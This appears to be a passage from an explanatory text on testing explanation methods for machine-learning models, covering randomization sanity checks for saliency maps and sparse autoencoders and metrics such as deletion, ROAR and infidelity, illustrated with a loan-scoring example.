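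With only four features, a single reset is also a noisy test, so even A would sometimes appear to have barely changed. The developer should draw several sets of new weights and average the results. Averaging matters less for images, which have many thousands of pixels.

### Resetting image networks

Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. These networks process an image in layers, from the pixels up to the scores for each class. In the main version of the test, the researchers started at the output layer and reset one more layer at each step, recomputing the saliency map each time, until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In another version, they reset one layer at a time and left the others intact, which shows how much a map depends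 on each layer.

They compared the maps before and after in four ways. Two were rank correlations across all the pixels, one with the signs of the attributions and one without. The third was structural similarity (SSIM), and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a baseline for no similarity, they also compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero.

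Adebayo and colleagues count plain gradients and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed when the network's weights were reset. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was reset. Neither did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel and so takes its fine detail from the former. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

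For the label test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until their answers matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images. A large network can do this by memorizing each image, but it does no better than guessing on new images. The high training accuracy means that these networks learned something, though nothing about how digits or clothes relate to their names. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, so a person could easily mistake one for a sensible explanation.

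The researchers compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. The researchers explain how this can happen in a network with a single layer and one three-by-three-pixel filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are switched on. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, so the edge stands out in the map even if the filter's weights are random. The researchers suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks, but they do not prove it.

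Grad-CAM passed because of the comparisons other than SSIM. On SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep their SSIM high, but a tester who used only SSIM would have had little reason to distinguish Grad-CAM from guided backpropagation.

### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

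The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attribution values. After they reset several blocks of the network, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation without signs was still high. With signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

The loan formula shows how this can happen to a method that is making no mistakes. Take an applicant whose feature values are 100, 10, 1 and 0, with a baseline input of zeros. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's value:

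| | Postcode | Debt | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights (3, 2, 1, 0) | 300 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| New weights (−1, 0.5, 3, 2) | −100 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Both rows are exactly right for their models. The order is the same in both when the signs are ignored, so the rank correlation is 1 and the method appears to ignore the model. When the signs are included, the postcode moves from first place to last, the correlation is −0.2, and the method passes the test. The order of the unsigned numbers depends on the large input values, almost regardless of the weights. Pixel values can have the same effect in a photograph and make the bird appear in the map.

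Sundararajan and Taly made the point about signs in a 2018 reply, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the input directly in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication. On Inception, leaving out the multiplication cut the similarity between the maps before and after a reset by almost half.

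The same researchers found no such problem in text. They reset the layers of a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attributions from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed immediately, and their similarity to the original attributions was typically near zero. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the attributions for these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancel out in the sum, so the input has little effect on the score. The same method can therefore fail a test on photographs and pass it on reviews.

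Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users look at their explanations both with and without the multiplication. The two versions measure different things, so passing the test is not reason enough to choose one over the other. Without the multiplication, the values show how sensitive the score is to each feature and no longer add up to the difference from the baseline.

The original warning still applies to many displays, because much software draws saliency maps without showing which values are positive and which are negative. Someone who sees only the bird's outline cannot tell a trained network from one with randomized weights, even if the signed values are accurate.

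### Why noise scores well

The random-number routine passes the loan test because its lists are unrelated to each other. Binder and colleagues prove that SSIM has the same weakness. SSIM compares two maps, X and Y, in small patches. For each patch it computes

SSIM = (2·μ_X·μ_Y + C₁)/(μ_X² + μ_Y² + C₁) × (2·σ_XY + C₂)/(σ_X² + σ_Y² + C₂)

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is the variance of brightness within the patch, and σ_XY is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

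Suppose two patches have the same average brightness, so the first factor of SSIM is 1, and each has a variance of 0.04, with C₂ = 0.0009. If their covariance is 0.03, SSIM is 0.0609/0.0809, or about 0.75. If one patch is random noise, the covariance is about zero, and SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Low similarity counts as a good result, so the noise scores far better than the real map. Binder and colleagues show that, for given averages, if the covariance can't be negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero.

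This problem is not limited to deliberately useless explanations. In typical deep networks, gradients vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Plain gradients may therefore pass partly because they depend on the model and partly because they are noisy, and the score can't be used to tell how much each contributes. Running the method twice on the unmodified model would identify a method that outputs random numbers, but it would not detect the noise in gradients, because they are the same on every run.

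### Why a faithful map may barely change

An accurate explanation can also score badly, because resetting a network's upper layers leaves the weights in the lower layers unchanged. Binder and colleagues write the model as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper layers, which the tester resets. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't either, whatever g does, so an accurate explanation has to give that pixel no credit both before and after the reset. For example, if a lender's software discards income before it applies any weights, new weights can't make income matter, and its correct contribution stays at zero.

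They demonstrate this on VGG-16, another photograph classifier, by resetting everything above the twelfth layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit back through the network layer by layer, marked the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course as unimportant both before and after the reset. The outlines of a fish and a flagstick stayed visible in its maps.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. By a theorem in the same paper, the chance that the less active group contributes more is at most about 3%. The parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the scrambled network's output too, and an accurate map should still highlight them.

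In some networks, resetting a layer hardly changes the model. Residual networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The explanation also changed little, as it should have, given how little the model had changed.

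These arguments arose because randomization tests and occlusion tests gave conflicting results. Occlusion tests cover the highest-ranked parts of an image and measure how far the model's score falls. On three networks and 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on an occlusion test than plain gradients, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients, even though guided backpropagation had one of the worst results on randomization.

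Binder and colleagues mostly blame the randomization test for this, but the occlusion result has a weakness too. They covered regions with a blurred copy of the photograph, which removes edges and texture. A method that only found the outlines of objects might do well, because blurring an object's outline would hurt almost any classifier. Running an edge detector through the same occlusion test would show how much of guided backpropagation's success could be achieved without any information about the model.

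They suggest either comparing only the parts of the image to which the lower layers respond, or subtracting whatever passes through the skip connections before comparing the explanations. Both refinements would make the test fairer, but they need a different calculation for each type of network, and much of the original test's appeal is that it works on any model with weights.

### The task and the network matter too

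Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images alone can make a method fail the test. Each image in the standard set of handwritten digits contains only a digit. A trained network has to rely on the digit, and an untrained one has nothing else to respond to, so the correct map may look much the same for both. The same could apply to photographs with one object in the middle.

To remove this problem, they deleted half of the digit in some images and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones. On whole digits, the guided backpropagation map for this network clearly differed from the map for a random network. They conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, since both can pass.

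That is a good argument against rejecting a method everywhere because it fails on one data set, but it doesn't make guided backpropagation safe to use on ordinary photographs. Someone debugging a bird classifier needs a map that changes when the classifier does, and passing the test on half-deleted digits doesn't show that the method will produce one.

The result of a randomization test can depend as much on the network as on the images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four explanation methods on three networks that find and name objects in pictures. They judged by eye how the maps changed after a complete reset of the network and scored each combination of method and network out of 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored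 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1.

Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLU units. The method discards negative signals at ReLUs, so without them it becomes the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the maps took on a checkerboard pattern after the reset, which kept SSIM high even though the grid had shifted. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections, but both results have clear mechanical causes, which makes the researchers' advice to test every combination of model and method convincing.

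### What a failure and a pass allow

When an explanation fails a randomization test, the tester should first check whether the model's outputs changed. If they barely did, there was no reason to expect the explanation to change. The tester should then check whether the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions and whether the method multiplies by the input. If the explanation still doesn't change when the outputs do, it is unsuitable for finding out what this model has learned, and the tester can stop using it to debug the model or detect bias in it. The failure would not show that the method is useless on text or on a network with different units.

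A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model. The reversed loan list passes, so accuracy needs separate evidence, such as setting a feature to 0 and running the model again. Similarity scores should not be used to rank methods that pass, because noise lowers the similarity and correct information about the lower layers raises it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the result only as a pass or fail. The original researchers hoped that their work would be a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

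Two controls are useful in the same comparison. An edge detector gives the similarity of an explanation that ignores the model, and a map of random noise gives the similarity of one that contains no information.

### Random language models with readable features

Researchers have applied the same idea to the internals of language models. For every word or piece of a word in a text, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. People can't read these numbers directly, and many of the numbers respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as legal terminology.

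An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use another language model to label them. This model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what score a model would get if it had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. One had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. They trained SAEs on all the versions in the normal way and scored 100 features from each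 SAE.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran a harsher control, feeding the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that even a repeated word had a different input each time. Scores in this control were close to chance. The interpretability score therefore measures something, but a network that has never learned any language can have it too.

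Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature was active on a single word or on many. In the trained models, features covered a wider range of words in the later layers, as one would expect if the model was building up abstract ideas. In the random models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. "Active on the word *river*" is an accurate description of such a feature and will get a high score, but it describes the input text and not anything the network computed from it.

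A random network can preserve such patterns because it treats the same word in a similar way each time, and most words are rare. In small experiments with artificial data, the researchers found that random layers can keep this sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it. They leave open which of these two effects explains their main result.

The finding is weaker for the smallest models, whose random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits earlier work on a single-layer model. Other researchers also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues have shown that a high average interpretability score is not enough to tell whether an SAE has found something the model learned, but they stress that this does not show SAEs to be useless on trained models.

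### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the active directions to rebuild the original activations. The researchers made three kinds of random control. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In the second, the directions could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (identical directions have a similarity of 1). In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance determined which texts activated each feature.

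They judged the SAEs by four common measures: an interpretability score, reconstruction, probing and editing. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE can reproduce. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.50. Editing tests whether changing the features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

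The headline result is that the random controls scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single control did all of this, as the results for one type of SAE on the Gemma-2-2B language model show:

| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
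| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the control with fixed directions, which was poor at editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the control with nearly fixed directions, which was worse at probing. Picking the best control separately for each measure makes the controls look stronger than any one of them is. The researchers ran 30 statistical comparisons per measure across two language models, and fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The paper's claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is therefore an overstatement.

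On single-feature probing, an SAE with random directions did almost as well as the trained SAE, beating guessing by 0.19 compared with 0.22. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will line up with a concept by luck. Reporting the trained SAE's score of 0.72 without this control would give the impression that training the directions had achieved much more than it had.

The editing score averages two things: whether the edit changes the intended fact, and whether it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fully succeeds at the second, so it scores about 0.5 overall. In a failed control on a different language model, Llama-3-8B, an SAE with fixed random directions reproduced none of the variation in the activations and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, but its editing score was still 0.485. The trained SAE scored 0.527, barely better than the failed control.

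It is debatable how random the second control is. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and the control's encoder trains normally. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the allowed directions matching a particular true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a direction might be useful without matching a true feature exactly. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the extra freedom allowed at 0.8.

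Defenders of SAEs could reply that features work in groups, so testing single features is the wrong test. The researchers answer with the five-feature version of the probing test, where the gap between the trained SAE and the best control ranged from 3% to 8%, which they call marginal. In the table, however, the gap grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five, which is weak evidence for the defenders' reply. For a new type of SAE, the researchers recommend training all three controls alongside it, using several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

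### Recovering features that are known to be there

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each SAE the correct total number of features and number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity with it of more than 0.8.

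When all the features were equally common, three of the four types reproduced about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK allows exactly the same number of active features for every input, whereas BatchTopK only fixes the average over a group of inputs. The researchers think the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

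In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types now reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't rule out missing most of the features. The test leaves out the correlations between features that occur in real models, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark that includes them.

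On real activations, random controls scored close to trained TopK SAEs, as they did with the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artifact of the simplified setting, but this doesn't follow from their results. They argue that the usual measures don't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so a small gap on those measures can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

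### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data with methods that were common at the time. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested a very large number of spots without adjusting for the false alarms that so many tests produce.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem and should adopt the same kind of remedy. A finding about a trained model should count only if the same analysis doesn't produce an equally good finding on random models. The paper turns this into a standard statistical test. The researcher computes a score for the trained model, repeats the whole analysis on B random models, and calculates

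p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random models rarely do as well. With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 random versions of BERT. Words such as "awful" indicate whether a review is positive or negative, and even a random network preserves enough information about the words for a probe to use. On parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random versions.

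A third experiment gave a more positive result. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept these but randomized all the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomized ones, so the later layers contribute something to the model's knowledge of geography, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

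Randomizing the whole model tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing everything except the word representations tests whether the later layers added anything. Researchers have to say which control they used, because a finding can pass one and fail the other.

The formula can mislead when it is used to test an explanation method. The paper suggests that, for feature attribution, the score could be the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of changing each feature. In the loan example, Explanation A has a perfect correlation of 1. But the method behind A is equally accurate for any other set of weights, so every random model also scores 1, and p = 1. Explanation B has a rank correlation of −0.4 with the true effects. With random weights, B would score at least that high in 19 of the 24 possible orders, so its p-value is about 0.8, which is better than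 A's even though B is useless. The test suits claims about what a particular model has learned, such as where Paris is, and not claims that a method describes models accurately.

The paper also responds to researchers who think the field needs better methods, not more statistics. It argues that many of the better methods, including comparisons with random networks, are statistical remedies that people have introduced one at a time. The critics have a point about guided backpropagation, since a user can switch to another method. But an SAE's probing score of 0.72 has no clear meaning until somebody measures what a random SAE would get.

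Even when a finding easily beats every random model, other explanations may also fit. The paper gives the example of a model with two internal parts that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either part is on. One explanation could mention only the first part and another only the second, and both would predict the output perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Forcing each part on separately and watching the output shows that both parts are connected to it.

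## Quantitative metrics

Anyone can set one feature to 0 by hand and run the loan model again. Most quantitative metrics automate some version of this test. They change many features in many inputs, compare the model's responses with the explanation, and combine the results into one score. The score is a proxy metric because it stands in for a quality, usually faithfulness, that nobody can measure directly. Twelve of the 34 survey respondents had used such a metric.

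Researchers have proposed many metrics for evaluating explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three large machine-learning conferences. The model classified 56% of them as claiming to test faithfulness and about 17% as proposing a new evaluation metric. These percentages are approximate, since 88% of the 25 answers the researchers checked by hand matched their own.

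### Deletion and insertion

The deletion metric removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and runs the model after each removal. "Removing" a feature means giving it its value in the baseline input. If the explanation has found the features that hold the score up, the score falls quickly, so a low average is good. For the loan applicant whose score is 6, with a baseline of zeros:

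| Features removed | A removes | Score | B removes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Postcode | 3 | Missed payments | 5 |
| 2 | Debt | 1 | Debt | 3 |
| 3 | Missed payments | 0 | Income | 3 |
| 4 | Income | 0 | Postcode | 0 |
| Mean | | 1.0 | | 2.75 |

Explanation A does better than B. A random order is a useful control. Each random removal takes away a quarter of the 6 points on average, so the expected scores are 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0, with a mean of 2.25. Explanation B therefore does worse than a random order, which comparing it only with A would not have shown.

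Papers report this curve in several ways. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for a common one, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which adds up the drops instead of the remaining scores:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)], for k = 1 to L

Here L is the number of removals, and researchers average the result over all images. A higher score is now better. With L = 4, A gets (3 + 5 + 6 + 6)/5 = 4.0 and B gets (1 + 3 + 3 + 6)/5 = 2.6.

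Insertion instead starts from the baseline input and restores the features, most important first, so a good explanation makes the score rise quickly. A's order gives scores of 3, 5, 6 and 6 (mean 5.0), and B's gives 1, 3, 3 and 6 (mean 3.25). For a plain sum, insertion adds no information beyond the deletion result, because the contributions of the restored and missing features always add up to 6 points.

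When features interact, the two approaches can contradict each other. Take the earlier model that flags anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment, and an applicant who has both. Suppose the explanation names only the bankruptcy. Two metrics for explanations that select features, which Shanklin and colleagues trace to a 2020 benchmark for text models, are:

- sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the named features), where lower is better
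- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(everything except the named features), where higher is better

The bankruptcy alone still triggers the flag, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is ideal. Without the bankruptcy, the court judgment triggers the flag, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result for this model. Both results are correct, since the bankruptcy is enough for the flag but not necessary. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third metric, infidelity, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

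Deletion and insertion also use only the order of the attributions, not their size. An explanation of (100, 2, 1, 0) ranks the features in the same order as A, so it would get the same score.

### What replaces a removed feature

If the baseline is instead an applicant whose postcode value is 1 and whose other features are all 0, removing the postcode no longer changes the score. A's order leaves scores of 6, 4, 3 and 3, with a mean of 4.0. B's order leaves 5, 3, 3 and 3, with a mean of 3.5, so B now does better, although the model and both explanations are unchanged.

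The second baseline changes the comparison from an all-zero input, which scores 0, to somebody with the same postcode as the applicant but no debts or missed payments, who scores 3. The explanation now has to account for the difference between that 3 and the applicant's 6. The postcode cannot contribute to this difference, because the two people share it. The correct contributions are now (0, 2, 1, 0), which neither A nor B matches. Removing features from the largest contribution to the smallest leaves scores of 4, 3, 3 and 3, with a mean of 3.25, which is better than both A and B. B beat A only because it happened to rank the postcode last.

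An evaluator should use the same baseline for the explanation and the metric, and choose one that fits the decision. An auditor who wants to know whether the postcode affects scores needs a baseline with a different postcode. Shanklin and colleagues report that American guidance gives two example methods for refusal letters. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with everyone who applied. The two methods could produce different reasons for the same refusal.

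For photographs, choosing a replacement value is harder because no pixel value obviously represents missing information. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion metric with 11 kinds of replacement, including black pixels, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a standard photograph classifier, using over 2,000 images. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could often have chosen one that favoured a particular method.

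They also prove that this happens even with a weighted sum, the simplest possible model. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input get the best possible deletion score if removal sets features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it if removal adds random noise. For the earlier applicant, with a postcode value of 1 and a debt value of 4, setting the debt to zero changes the score most, but if the same noise is added to each feature, the noise in the postcode changes it most.

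Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that removal can also push a photograph outside the model's training distribution, and that this damage may itself lower the score. Picard and colleagues measured the damage as the distance, in the network's internal representation, between each altered image and the nearest image from that distribution. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it.

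This makes another result, that insertion rankings hardly changed with the baseline, less reassuring than it looks. Insertion begins with an almost empty image, and the methods that do best are those that most quickly restore something the network can recognize. The rankings may be stable because they all reflect how the network handles strange images.

None of the usual fixes removes the problem. Filling the removed region with a blurred copy of the photograph, as Binder and colleagues did in their occlusion test, keeps the image more natural but leaves some information in place. Filling it with a generated background can be worse. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow, the generator will replace any removed snow with more snow, and the score won't fall. Even a completely blanked image isn't neutral, since Picard and colleagues found that the network still made confident predictions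 for most of their baselines.

They propose computing an image for each network that brings the activations just before its final layer close to zero. This image removed more information with less damage than the standard baselines. That result is partly true by construction, because they measured the remaining information by the network's output, which depends directly on those activations. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

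### Removing features and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). If damaged images are the problem, the evaluator can train a model that is used to them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training image.
2. Replace the most important pixels, for example the top 10%, in each image.
3. Train a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images.
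4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original network.

The score is the loss of accuracy:

ROAR score = accuracy of the original network − accuracy of the retrained network

A large loss suggests that the method found pixels the task depends on. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because it needs new training at every removal level, which takes a great deal of computing, and because it evaluates a method as a whole, so it can't judge a single saliency map.

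Retraining also changes what the metric measures. Suppose a lender's data include total debt and monthly repayments, which carry nearly the same information, and the original model uses only total debt. A correct explanation ranks total debt highly. When total debt is removed, the retrained model uses monthly repayments instead and is about as accurate as before, so the correct explanation scores poorly on ROAR. The metric measures how much information about the outcome only the removed features contain, which depends on the data as much as the model. In photographs, the shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer, as when the hole has the outline of a bird. ROAR can help a developer compare methods for a type of image, but it would be the wrong test for the reasons a lender gives in a refusal letter.

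### Using the numbers

Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues trace to Yeh and others, tests the attributions as forecasts. The evaluator draws random changes to the input, and for each one compares the change in score that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, and φ·I multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better. For our applicant, whose features all equal 1, A's forecasts are exact whatever the evaluator changes, so its infidelity is 0. If the evaluator resets one feature at a time, B's forecasts are wrong by 3, 0, 2 and 1, so its infidelity is (9 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 3.5.

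The evaluator chooses the changes, and a poor choice can make the test almost worthless. If the only change is to reset all four features at once, the test amounts to the adding-up check: B predicts a drop of 6, the score drops by 6, and B's infidelity is 0.

Infidelity can also be high for a correct explanation if the units don't match. The formula requires a slope, such as the change in score per unit of debt, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients report contributions. For the applicant whose debt is 4, the correct contribution of debt relative to zero is 8. Multiplying this by the change of 4 gives a predicted drop of 32, when the real drop is 8. The evaluator therefore has to divide each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline before applying the formula.

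A related metric, faithfulness correlation, resets random groups of features and calculates the correlation between the groups' total attributions and the resulting drops in score. With groups of one feature, A's correlation is 1 and B's is −0.4. The attributions don't have to match the exact size of the drops, so doubling all of A's attributions would leave its correlation at 1.

### Stability and sparsity

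Stability metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One of them, the local Lipschitz estimate, is

largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for inputs x′ close to x

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. Lower means more stable. Explanation B never changes, so it gets a perfect 0. Explanation A gets 3, because raising the postcode value by 0.1 correctly raises its contribution by 0.3. A's instability comes entirely from describing the model accurately.

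Stability can still be useful. If two nearly identical applicants get almost the same score for the same reasons, but the explanation lists entirely different reasons for each, then the explanation is probably wrong. Some stability metrics account for changes in the model's output by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the output. Stability is informative when the model is known to behave smoothly, but it should never be the only metric.

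Sparsity metrics measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. A common one is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of incomes. With the attributions' absolute values sorted from smallest, a₁, to largest, aₙ, it is

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1)·aᵢ / (n·Σaᵢ)

A and B contain the same four numbers, so both get 10/24, or about 0.42. The calculation doesn't use the model, so an explanation that gives all 6 points to income, the one feature the model ignores, still gets 0.75, the maximum for four features. Sparsity measures how easy an explanation is to read, and a team should consider it only after checking faithfulness.

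Complexity metrics can mislead for images, even as measures of readability. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that three such metrics rated the smooth, compact maps of Grad-CAM and similar methods as more complex than maps of scattered pixels, whereas people would probably say the opposite. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so a few hundred isolated dots count as simpler than one large patch.

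### Whether the metrics are reliable

Researchers can't directly check whether a metric measures faithfulness, because they have no ground truth to compare it with. But they can test whether its results are consistent, and a metric that gives inconsistent results can't be a good measure.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers routinely ask whether several examiners would give the same person similar marks. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes and ran four attribution methods, plus an edge detector that ignores the network, on 10,000 test images. Each image then acted as an examiner that ranked the methods. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

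α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC after 100 removed pixels. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37 when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and to 0.13 when they were replaced with random colours. For a metric that tests one pixel at a time, alpha never exceeded 0.18. The method with the best average score may therefore do worse than its rivals on a particular image. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the metric is flawed, because one method could really be better for images of frogs and another for images of trucks.

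The researchers found a more serious problem when they ran AOPC in reverse, removing the least important pixels first, so that a good explanation should keep the score high. The ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best, so a tester who used only this version would have preferred a method that uses no information about the model. The detector did well because large areas of uniform colour contain no edges. It ranks these areas as unimportant, and replacing them with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

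The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. For a given attribution method, the correlation between the one-pixel metric and AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. Correlations between the two removal orders were as high as 0.77, but because a low score is good in one order and a high score is good in the other, this means that a method tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. This is probably because the network's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels the tester removes. These results come from one small network, and the researchers present them as proof only that metrics can be unreliable.

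*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a general test of metrics. A good metric's results should barely change when a little noise is added to the image or the network, and should change a lot when either is disrupted enough to change the prediction. MetaQuantus combines four measurements of this behaviour into a score between 0 and 1. On a large set of photographs, the ten metrics tested scored between 0.480 and 0.698. The lowest score was for faithfulness correlation and the highest was for pixel-flipping, a version of deletion, although both are meant to measure faithfulness.

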